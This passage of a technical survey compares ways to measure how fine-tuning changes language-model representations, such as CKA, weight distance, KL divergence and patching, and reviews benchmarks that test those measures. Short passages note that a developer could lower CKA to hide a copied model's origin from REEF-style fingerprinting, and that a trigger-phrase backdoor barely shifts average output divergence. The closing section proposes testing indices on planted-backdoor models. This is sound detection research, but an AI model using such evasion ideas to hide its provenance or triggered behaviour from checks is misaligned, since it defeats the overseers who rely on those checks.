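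Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks remove most of this freedom. They prove that if two networks solve a hard task with no spare neurons, and a linear map relates their activations in each of two adjacent layers, then individual neurons in the first of those layers match across the networks. They conclude that the choice of index matters little for such tasks. That conclusion doesn't extend safely to CKA, because in networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, their definition of a match lets each neuron have its own scale. Different scales can change CKA, as with the factors a and b above. Pretrained models also have spare capacity, as the removable top layers of RoBERTa showed.

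### Similarity as mutual reconstruction

One can define representational similarity so that it guarantees functional similarity. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two layers representationally similar if they hold exactly the same information about the input, and functionally similar for a task if they hold the same information about the correct answer. If the input determines the answer, representational similarity implies functional similarity, because processing the input can't create information that it lacked. The reverse fails, since two layers can keep everything a task needs but discard different irrelevant details.

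One similarity index measures how well a map from a chosen family, such as rotations or all linear maps with an added constant, can reconstruct each layer from the other. The score is the fraction of variance explained in the worse of the two directions. In a test on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, as the score approached 1, so did the chance that one network's later layers could work almost as well on the other's activations after a small trained adapter. Many pairs with low scores also passed that test.

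The guarantee doesn't extend to CKA, for two reasons. First, it applies only to perfect reconstruction, which leaves out no direction, however small its variance. At scores slightly below 1, both measures can miss the loss of a small component, and CKA misses more, as in the earlier two-neuron layer. Second, a low CKA is uninformative. For example, the two linear networks with a CKA of 0.02 can reconstruct each other exactly, as long as the allowed maps include stretching.

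"Equal function" is also defined loosely here. The reflected layer in the last section reversed every prediction, yet it counts as functionally similar to the original because an adapter can reflect it back. A fine-tuned model has no such adapter when it runs.

Almudévar and Ortega did find that CKA follows their score closely when the maps are approximately rotations with one overall change of scale (R² = 0.937, against 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA). But they tested only simple fully connected image classifiers, not transformers. The fit shows that CKA is a good stand-in for reconstruction in ordinarily trained networks, though it isn't in the constructed networks above.

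### Unknown training procedures and CKA as a training loss

Davari and colleagues advise most caution with CKA when the procedure that produced a model is unknown, inconsistent or uncontrolled, as with openly released pretrained models. They say they don't mean to discredit CKA. A researcher who ran the fine-tuning and knows that the loss contained no similarity term has little reason to suspect manipulation.

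*REEF* (2024) uses CKA to test whether a suspect language model derives from another. Models derived from Llama 2 7B, including fine-tuned ones, had an average CKA of 0.993 with it at corresponding layers, while unrelated models scored low. A developer hiding the origin of a copied model might try to lower that score with a loss like Davari and colleagues'. Their experiments used small image classifiers, so they don't show whether this would work on a model the size of Llama 2 7B.

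The test could also give a wrong result when no one is trying to fool it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that REEF uses 200 samples, and that unrelated layers can score high with so few. By the earlier formula, random layers of 4,096 neurons would score 0.95. REEF reports low scores for unrelated models, which suggests that real layers vary in far fewer directions, but debiased CKA would remove the doubt about sample size.

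Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, trained groups of image classifiers with a CKA-based loss term that pushes the members' Gram matrices apart. The groups kept their accuracy and became better at recognising unfamiliar images. This is further evidence that layers can become less similar with little harm to task performance, here between separate networks.

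Their analysis also shows a weakness of CKA as a penalty for keeping a fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so its slope is close to zero when the angle is small. At a CKA of 0.9999, the slope is about a thirtieth of what it is at 0.9. Fine-tuning starts from a CKA of exactly 1 with the pretrained model, so the penalty has little effect until the layer has already moved. Smerkous and colleagues replaced the cosine with a term that grows as the angle shrinks, which suits making networks differ but not keeping one close to its starting point. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that training with CKA can also be unstable in LoRA fine-tuning.

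Developers who add a penalty to keep CKA high usually assume that a higher CKA means a better-preserved model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* by damaging language models and then fine-tuning them to imitate the undamaged versions. When the damage came from storing the weights at lower precision, last-layer CKA rose as performance recovered, and penalising the rise weakened the recovery. When the damage came from deleting weights, performance sometimes recovered while CKA fell or stalled. The paper gives conflicting accounts of a third kind of damage, in which models forget old skills while learning new ones.

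When the training loss includes a CKA penalty, an index not used in the loss, such as Procrustes distance, is a more independent check than CKA. So is performance on the tasks the penalty was meant to protect.

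## Weight distance, output divergence and causal tests as alternatives

Researchers can also check a similarity score against measures that don't compare how a layer arranges its examples. Weight distance needs no inputs. Output divergence compares the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models, and activation differences compare each example's activations before and after fine-tuning. Causal tests alter part of a model and measure the effect on its answers.

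### Weight distance

Let W be a weight matrix in the pretrained model and W′ the same matrix after fine-tuning. The absolute weight distance is ‖W′ − W‖, and the relative distance divides this by ‖W‖. For a layer with several matrices, each norm is the square root of the sum of the matrices' squared norms. The calculation uses only the layer's own weights, so unlike a CKA curve, it isn't affected by changes to earlier layers.

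Two weight changes of equal size can have very different effects. In the earlier two-neuron example, neuron 1 had a standard deviation of 10 and neuron 2 a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes input from both. Raising its weight on neuron 1 by 0.1 adds a signal with variance 1 (0.1² × 100) to its input, while raising its weight on neuron 2 by 0.1 adds a signal with variance 0.01. The weight distance is 0.1 in both cases. If neuron 2 were zero on every input, the second change would have no effect.

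An update's effect on the output also depends on its structure. If an update of norm δ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers, it moves the output for an input x by about δ‖x‖/64, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. A rank-1 update of the same norm, aligned with x, moves it by δ‖x‖. Weight distance could therefore understate LoRA's effect relative to that of full fine-tuning.

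Weights can also change without changing the function. In an attention block without bias terms, multiplying the value matrix by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 leaves the block's output unchanged. The relative distances of the two matrices from their originals are then 9 and 0.9, although the output's CKA with the original is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to rescale matrices like this, so the problem is more serious for separately trained networks.

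### Counting unchanged weights after reinforcement learning

Some studies count the weights that changed instead of measuring how far they moved. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after training and found that 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with only 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. They then repeated the reinforcement learning for one model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting model scored 72.2 percent on a set of maths problems, compared with 69.8 percent when every weight could change.

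The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.001 the gap is about 0.000008, so a weight there can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. For one model, reducing the tolerance to 0.00000001 lowered the unchanged share from 96 to 72 percent.

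*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted weights as unchanged using a tolerance proportional to each weight, which in bfloat16 amounts to requiring exact equality. By this measure, 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, so the gap between the two kinds of training is real. But the unchanged weights largely disappeared when the researchers raised the learning rate, which suggests that rounding had hidden many small updates.

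In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of weights in their runs received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent kept the same bfloat16 value. That value changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, or 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. At their learning rate of 0.000003, that takes more than ten steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates accumulate, so a distance computed from that copy would include them.

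Studies also disagree about where the changes are. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly over nearly all layers, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of them in the middle layers. *Sparsity Curse* also reports that two reinforcement-learning models' updates to the same layer were nearly at right angles to each other. Zhu and colleagues found that separate runs from one base model changed many of the same weights, more than chance would predict. These two findings are compatible because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

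Knowing exactly which weights changed doesn't show where an ability is located. Kowsher and colleagues argue that training almost any wide enough slice of a pretrained weight matrix improves performance on a new task, and that training a few slices in different layers can match full fine-tuning. If so, the location of the changed weights would depend on which slices the researcher chose to train.

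### Output divergence

For one input, let p(y) be the probability that the pretrained model assigns to next token y, and q(y) the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

where the sum runs over all tokens. Researchers average it over inputs or, for longer texts, over token positions. Suppose the pretrained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.23, but swapping the two models changes it to 0.31.

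The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry. It is the mean of KL(p, m) and KL(q, m), where m is the average of p and q. It is 0.06 in the example and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

Output divergence detects changes that similarity indices are designed to ignore. In the earlier example, reflecting a layer reversed every prediction but left the layer's CKA with the original at 1. If the classifier had given probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, reversing them would produce a KL divergence of 1.76 nats.

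Average KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs covers only the inputs that the researcher tried. Suppose fine-tuning changes the outputs only when a trigger phrase appears, and the divergence on those prompts is 5. If one test prompt in 1,000 contains the phrase, the average is 0.005, and if none do, it is 0. KL also gives little weight to rare outputs. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful token from one in a million to one in 10,000, the divergence rises by only about 0.0001. Because KL gives one number for the whole model, it also can't show which layer caused the change.

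Output divergence on the fine-tuning task can predict effects on other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each with many training settings. They measured forgetting by the drop in scores on unrelated tests. KL divergence from the base model, measured only on the new task, explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change and the share of unchanged weights did not consistently predict forgetting.

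Shenfeld and colleagues could test the relationship directly in a small image classifier, where KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. They constructed training labels that solved the new task with the smallest possible divergence from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes from a three-layer network trained on small images.

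### What similar outputs imply about the last layer

A small output divergence doesn't guarantee that two models have similar representations. Most language models score each possible next token by taking the dot product of its vector with the final layer's activations, then turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If two such models always give identical probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their final-layer activations, provided that the activations and the token vectors each span the whole space. All canonical correlations are then 1, but CKA can still be low because the map may stretch some directions more than others.

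Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have dissimilar representations when their output probabilities are close but not equal. In their construction, each model groups its inputs into clusters, one near each label's vector, and the second model swaps the positions of some clusters along with their label vectors. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models assign higher probability to the same labels, so the KL divergence between them shrinks, but the clusters don't move. As the length rose from 3 to 18, KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

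A similar rearrangement appeared in two image classifiers with nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) and a mean CCA of 0.55. But the KL divergence between these classifiers was about 1.1, so their output distributions were not close despite their similar losses. A fine-tuned model also starts with the pretrained model's clusters, which makes a wholesale rearrangement less likely.

A different output measure does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define the logit distance d as the root mean squared distance between two models' logits, after subtracting each input's mean logit. Let m be the number of neurons in the final layer, and μ the smallest nonzero variance among the principal components of the pretrained model's logits, of which there must be m. Then

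mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

The bound follows in four steps:

1. Rotate the pretrained logits onto their m principal components and scale each component to variance 1. This is an invertible linear map of the pretrained activations, so it leaves the canonical correlations with the fine-tuned activations unchanged.
2. Apply the same rotation and scaling to the fine-tuned logits, which are a linear function of the fine-tuned activations. They now predict the scaled pretrained logits with a total squared error of at most d²/μ, since the scaling divides each error by at least √μ.
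3. The best linear prediction has a total squared error of (1 − ρ₁²) + … + (1 − ρₘ²), so this sum is also at most d²/μ.
4. No correlation exceeds 1, so each ρᵢ is at least as large as its square. Dividing by m gives the bound.

KL divergence provides a similar guarantee only if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so even at a KL divergence of 0.001 this bound is at least about 23,000. Jensen-Shannon divergence has essentially the same weakness. Logit distance avoids it, but it counts every token equally, including thousands that neither model would ever produce.

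### Activation differences and cosine similarity

Because a fine-tuned model inherits its neurons from the pretrained model, researchers can compare the two models' activations directly. If X and Y are the pretrained and fine-tuned activations at a layer on the same n inputs, the relative activation difference is ‖Y − X‖/‖X‖. Without centering, the squared numerator is the sum of n times the squared length of the average shift and the squared norm of the centered difference. Reporting both terms shows how much of the change CKA would miss because it centers activations.

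Cosine similarity compares the direction of each example's activations before and after fine-tuning:

cosine = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

Here x and y are matching rows of X and Y, and researchers average the result over examples. Cosine similarity and CKA can disagree in either direction. If the earlier layer has activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), rotating all four by 90 degrees gives a cosine similarity of 0 for every example, while CKA stays at 1. Multiplying the first and last examples by 10 instead leaves every cosine at 1, while CKA falls to 0.71.

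Cosine similarity detects when fine-tuning rotates the activations, but it falls even if the later weights compensate for the rotation and the output stays the same. It ignores changes in the length of each example's activation vector, which may matter little in transformers that rescale each token's activations before every block. As with CKA, a single outlier dimension can dominate it.

### Whether low CKA is definitive evidence

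*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) computes cosine similarity on centered activations alongside linear CKA. It fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using either clean data or data in which 20 to 40 percent of the examples had wrong labels, typing errors or grammatical errors. It compared the clean and noisy copies layer by layer, so its scores describe the effect of bad data, not of fine-tuning itself.

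According to the study, a rotation would lower cosine similarity but leave CKA near 1, so a low CKA is "definitive evidence" that training fundamentally altered the relations between examples. This conclusion is partly correct. CKA equals 1 only when the two centered Gram matrices are proportional, so a low score does mean that the relations between the sampled examples changed.

However, the study's results don't justify the word "fundamentally". As earlier examples showed, a single outlier neuron or distant example can make CKA very low, and so can harmless differences in scale between networks with identical outputs. The study doesn't report CKA with outliers removed, and centered cosine similarity can't rule out their influence because outliers affect it too.

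The study's seed baseline is more convincing. Clean models trained with different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890 with one another, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for the noisy conditions. Seed variation in clean training is too small to explain this gap. But noisy training was much less stable. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, three seeds of Llama 2 reached accuracies of 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 percent. Comparing noisy runs with one another would show how much of their difference from the clean models they share.

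The study also separated test examples whose predictions changed under noise from those whose predictions didn't. For Qwen2 on sentiment, with 40 percent of labels flipped, last-layer CKA was 0.260 on the first group and 0.612 on the second. CKA was thus lower where predictions changed, but it was also well below the seed baseline where they stayed the same. For Llama 2 on question answering, CKA was slightly higher on the examples whose predictions changed.

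### Causal tests

Besides freezing or removing layers, a researcher can use activation patching, which replaces a component's activations during one run with those from another and measures how much the output changes. Testing every connection this way is slow, so attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients.

Li and colleagues used attribution patching to compare the layers that change most with the layers that matter most. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and translation. To create corrupted inputs, they masked the sentiment words, the answer in the passage or the entire English sentence. They then scored each connection between two components, such as an attention head and a later feed-forward block:

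score = |average of g · (a − a′)|

Here a is the activation on the clean input and a′ is the activation on the corrupted one. The gradient g estimates how fast the model's margin for the right answer over the strongest wrong one changes with that activation. A high score means the connection carries information that the corruption removed and that the model uses to answer.

Li and colleagues checked the estimates by intervening on the connections. Keeping only the 400 highest-scoring connections preserved at least 90 percent of performance in the settings they tested. Replacing the activations on those connections with corrupted ones lowered performance by 79 to 86 percent. But doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44 to 67 percent, so the other connections also mattered substantially.

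Li and colleagues found that the important connections were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. CKA fell most near the output, but the layers that changed most were often not the ones with the highest importance scores. They describe the relationship between change and importance as weak but report no correlation coefficient. Their main layer-by-layer comparison uses changes in attention patterns, with CKA only as a supplement. The study is good evidence against assuming that a layer with low CKA is important, but they didn't measure how well CKA predicts importance.

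Attribution patching also measures how much the fine-tuned model uses a component, but that component may have done the same job before fine-tuning. The weight-restoring experiments of Liu and colleagues measured how much the model depended on the changes from fine-tuning, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing the changes that fine-tuning makes. Fine-tuning a model on one task generally harmed its performance on an unrelated task, and the harm was greater when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. They therefore froze the shared components and fine-tuned the rest. In all nine comparisons, performance on the unrelated task was 2 to 84 percent better than after ordinary fine-tuning, so updates to the shared components caused at least some of the damage.

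Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only three kinds of task and four fairly small models, and may not extend to reasoning tasks or larger models. Attribution patching is also a linear approximation, and its scores depend on how one corrupts the input. In GPT-2 on sentiment classification, the rankings of connections before and after changing the masking word correlated at 0.71 to 0.72.

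### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights did training change? | Absolute and relative weight distance | Equal distances can have very different effects |
| Did the predictions change on these inputs? | KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence | Misses untested inputs and doesn't locate the change |
| Did unlikely outputs change as well? | Logit distance | Counts tokens that the model would never produce |
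| Did each example's activations move? | Activation difference, cosine similarity | Also detects rotations that later weights undo |
| Did the relations between examples change? | CKA, RSA or Procrustes distance | Can miss changes in behaviour or exaggerate harmless ones |
| Can a simple classifier still extract a property? | Probe | The model may not use that property |
| Which components does the fine-tuned model use for a task? | Activation or attribution patching | Some may have done the same job before fine-tuning |
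| Does the new behaviour need the change in this layer? | Restoring the layer's pretrained weights | Restored weights may not fit the layers around them |

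## Benchmarks that test the indices against known differences

Many of the failures described so far were each found in a single network or constructed example, so they show that an index can go wrong but not how often. A benchmark computes several indices on one large collection of models and checks each index against a known answer. Researchers can't look up the true similarity of two layers, so they have to obtain that answer another way.

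Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, distinguish two ways to test a similarity index. Grounding by prediction means measuring how differently pairs of models behave, then checking whether the index gives lower similarity to pairs that behave more differently. Grounding by design means training groups of models under different conditions, then checking whether the index rates models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. The layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues used grounding by design, with layers at the same depth forming each group.

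Either approach can give a good index a low score. Almudévar and Ortega showed that two models can give the same answers from different representations, so grounding by prediction penalizes an index that correctly detects the difference. Grounding by design depends on whether the training conditions changed the representations. Klabunde and colleagues checked this by testing how each group of models behaved, and dropped groups they couldn't clearly tell apart.

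### Rank correlations with behaviour

Ding and colleagues introduced the prediction approach in 2021, with this procedure:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in a chosen way, such as random seed or layer depth.
2. Choose a reference, normally the representation with the highest accuracy on some task.
3. For every representation in the set, compute its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy between the two.
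4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy gaps.

They chose the most accurate model as the reference because inaccurate models make different mistakes from one another, so an inaccurate reference might be further from other inaccurate models than from accurate ones. They didn't expect correlations near 1, since an index responds to every difference between two layers and each task measures only one kind. The table gives Spearman correlations for their language models.

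| What varied | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed, layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed, layer | Probe: film-review sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed, deleted components | Probe: film-review sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
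| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The layer-depth rows quantify the seed test described earlier, which PWCCA failed because it responded more to a change of pretraining seed than to a change of layer. Probe accuracy depends strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed, so such an index predicts accuracy less well.

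The same sensitivity to seeds was an advantage on HANS. In the subset of HANS used here, the second sentence of each pair reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary MNLI pairs, but their accuracy on the HANS subset ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent.

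Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary MNLI sentences, yet the indices detected differences in how the models handle unusual inputs. PWCCA and Procrustes distance detected these differences better than CKA, and the gaps between the three indices were statistically significant at most layers. This is the most relevant of their tests for fine-tuning because the models share a starting point. Even so, a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in the ranks.

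The stress tests use sentence pairs whose correct label depends on antonyms or numbers. The 100 models came from ten pretraining seeds, each fine-tuned with ten seeds. No index did well, and on the numerical test the correlations at most layers were not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because accuracy varied less between these models than it did on HANS, or because variation from two sources is harder to track.

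### The six tests in ReSi

Klabunde and colleagues compared 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). They used two tests of the prediction kind and four of the design kind:

- Accuracy difference: train ten models that differ only in seed, and correlate similarity with the gap in accuracy over all 45 pairs.
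- Output difference: use the same models, but correlate similarity with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their predictions, or with how often their top answers differ.
- Label randomisation: separate models trained on correct labels from models that had to memorise random ones.
- Shortcuts: separate models by how reliably an artificial clue in the training data gave away the label.
- Augmentation: separate models by how heavily the researchers had altered the training inputs, for example by swapping and deleting words.
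- Layer monotonicity: check that neighbouring layers of one network are more similar than distant ones.

No measure did well throughout. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The next table gives results for BERT on SST-2, a film-review dataset. The accuracy, output and layer order columns contain Spearman correlations, with the sign set so that higher is better. The label and shortcut columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores above every pair from different groups. With three groups of five models, 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group, so random scores would give about 0.29.

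| Index | Accuracy difference | Output divergence | Random labels | Shortcuts | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, unit norm | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, original scale | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
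| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

CKA tracked differences in models' outputs but not in their accuracy. Accuracy is a coarser measure because equally accurate models can disagree on many sentences. CKA was also only slightly better than chance at identifying models that had learned to rely on the shortcut, so it is unlikely to reveal whether a fine-tuned model has learned a spurious clue.

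PWCCA probably did poorly on SST-2 more because of the small sample than because of the index itself. The validation set has 872 sentences and BERT has 768 neurons per layer, so by the dimension count given earlier, at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations equal 1 whatever the layers contain. On MNLI, whose validation set has nearly 10,000 sentence pairs, PWCCA's correlation with output divergence was 0.22 for BERT and 0.53 for SmolLM2, a larger language model.

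The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether Klabunde and colleagues scaled each representation to unit norm. Scaling cut the score for detecting random labels from 0.86 to 0.49. It lowered the correlation with output divergence from 0.76 to 0.40 for ALBERT on SST-2, but raised it from 0.07 to 0.26 for BERT on MNLI. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that where scaling makes an index worse, the size of the activations may be meaningful. A fine-tuned model starts at the same scale as its pretrained version, so any change in scale comes from fine-tuning, and both the scaled and unscaled versions are worth computing.

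The BERT models in these tests came from different pretraining seeds, because fine-tuning with different seeds changes BERT relatively little. For ALBERT and for SmolLM2, all the models started from the same pretrained weights, as they would in a fine-tuning study. On SST-2, CKA's correlation with the accuracy difference was 0.66 for ALBERT and 0.48 for SmolLM2, far above the −0.06 for BERT. On MNLI it was about 0.2 for all three. For SmolLM2, CKA's correlation with output divergence was 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.08 on MNLI, so how useful the index looks for a given model can depend on the dataset.

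### Why the two studies rank CKA and Procrustes distance differently

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance as the most consistent index, while Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the closely related distance correlation for language models. The disagreement is smaller than these recommendations suggest, because Procrustes distance ranked only slightly ahead of CKA on images and graphs in ReSi. In the language tests by Ding and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.58 for Procrustes distance and 0.56 for CKA.

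Most of that gap comes from the test in which Ding and colleagues deleted small principal components, to which CKA gives almost no weight. Without that test, both indices average 0.52 across the other five rows of their table. ReSi has no comparable test. Its training on random labels, for instance, probably changes a model's largest components too.

Ding and colleagues averaged their HANS and stress-test results over every layer, whereas Klabunde and colleagues used only the last hidden layer, except in their test of layer order. They chose that layer because a model's predictions come directly from it, so they could check that its contents matched the intended behaviour. Ding and colleagues' results are more relevant to a researcher interpreting a curve over all layers, but their HANS test has a weakness. It compares each layer with the accuracy of the whole model, and some layers may not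 contribute to the difference in accuracy.

The results also depend on which behaviour the indices are tested against. Ding and colleagues used accuracy on unusual inputs, where copies of one model can differ enormously, and compared every model with a single reference. Klabunde and colleagues used ordinary test data and compared all pairs. These choices probably explain part of the difference in results on models that share a starting point. Procrustes distance beat CKA on HANS, but CKA correlated more strongly with accuracy differences for ALBERT and SmolLM2 on both datasets.

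### Later benchmarks

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, reran parts of both benchmarks with a version of CKA that combines several layers. They center each layer's Gram matrix, rescale it and add a constant so that each row contains non-negative numbers that sum to 1, multiply the matrices of the chosen layers together, and compute CKA between the two networks' products. On SST-2, its correlation with accuracy differences was 0.43 for BERT, compared with −0.06 for ordinary CKA, and 0.58 for SmolLM2, compared with 0.48. On the stress tests that had defeated every index, it reached 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers. (Their table labels these as Kendall correlations, but its figures for the older indices match Ding and colleagues' Spearman values.)

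These gains may be somewhat optimistic because each test uses the layers that worked best for it. Those were layers spread across the network for predicting accuracy differences, and the deepest layers for predicting output divergence. A researcher with one fine-tuned model has no such results to show which layers to use.

The method also worsens CKA's tendency to favor high-variance components. Centering the product removes the added constants and leaves the product of the centered Gram matrices. In the earlier example of a layer with variances of 100 and 1, CKA weights the large component 10,000 times as much as the small one. If two layers both have this structure and their components match across examples, the combined score weights the large component 100 million times as much.

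Wu and colleagues built a benchmark by grouping 35 image models, all trained on the same 1,000-class ImageNet data, by architecture and by whether training used labels. They scored each index by the gap between average similarity within and across groups, divided by the typical spread of the similarity scores. RSA scored 3.95, linear CKA 3.91 and an index that softly matches individual neurons 3.59. Linear regression, which allows much more flexible mappings between layers, separated the groups less well. Combining the similarity scores from several indices worked better than using any single index. This is good evidence that CKA and RSA can tell families of models apart, but a different architecture is a much larger change than fine-tuning.

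### Comparing a model with its own starting point

The benchmarks by Ding and colleagues and by Klabunde and colleagues mostly compare finished models with one another. A fine-tuning study compares a model with its own earlier state, so an index that does well on these benchmarks may not do well in such a study. Fine-tuned models often score above 0.9 against the pretrained model. In that range, the large components have barely moved and the remaining differences between indices matter most.

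Among recent papers, the nearest to a direct test is *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, which compared models of known origin. It computed CKA at layer 18 on the last token of 200 prompts for the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven language models. CKA averaged 0.84 between a base model and its own instruction-tuned version and 0.72 between unrelated models. With debiased CKA, the averages were 0.80 and 0.65. Under both measures, the scores for related and unrelated pairs overlapped. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B was more similar to the base version of Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

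Sample-size bias can't explain the high scores for unrelated models, because the scores stayed high after debiasing. Replacing the base models' weights with random ones lowered the average debiased score between different models from 0.69 to 0.46, so training accounts for part of the similarity. The scores for unrelated models are a useful baseline for fine-tuning studies. On these prompts, a score of 0.80 is less than halfway from that baseline to a perfect match.

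These results differ sharply from the near-perfect scores in *REEF* between Llama 2 7B and models derived from it. Even different layers averaged 0.971 there, which leaves little room to distinguish one layer from another. The choice of models may explain the difference, since instruction tuning can be light or heavy. Neither study measured how much each derived model's behaviour had changed, so a low score for Qwen3 might correctly reflect heavy fine-tuning.

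Some studies have compared performance with the similarity between the fine-tuned model and its starting model, with mixed results. In the CLIP study described earlier, CKA closely tracked the general ability that remained after fine-tuning. *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025) fine-tuned several image models on medical pictures, with 20 runs per task, and found much weaker correlations for some of them. CKA had a negligible correlation with both measures of performance for DINOv2. For OpenCLIP, it had little correlation with one measure and a moderate correlation with the other. The study grouped runs into intervals of similarity and correlated the averages, which usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is for single runs.

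A benchmark for measuring what fine-tuning changes should score many fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model against the original. Ten copies would be too few. Although they form 45 pairs with one another, they give only ten scores against the original, and a rank correlation across ten scores has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With 100 copies, the threshold falls to about 0.2.

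The copies should include both consequential and inconsequential changes. Ding and colleagues suggest testing interpretability tools on models with planted backdoors. This test would show whether an index detects new behaviour on rare inputs. Each backdoored copy needs a comparison copy trained for the same amount on harmless data, as in the test of emergent misalignment proposed earlier. Davari and colleagues' method of altering a network's representations while keeping its outputs nearly fixed could supply the inconsequential changes.

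The measure of behaviour also has to be sensitive enough to detect the changes. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) followed several language models through low-rank fine-tuning. TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral refused about 2 to 3 percent of harmful requests throughout, although their representations reorganised substantially. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between successive versions' next-token predictions showed that their outputs had changed. A benchmark that used only refusal rates would have counted any change an index detected in these models as a false alarm.

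Testing an index's scores for single layers requires a known answer for each layer, which whole-model accuracy can't provide. One could get it by restoring one layer's pretrained weights and measuring the effect on the outputs, as Liu and colleagues did for small groups of layers. Each index's layer scores could then be rank-correlated with these effects, separately on task text and general text, since a layer may matter for one and not the other.
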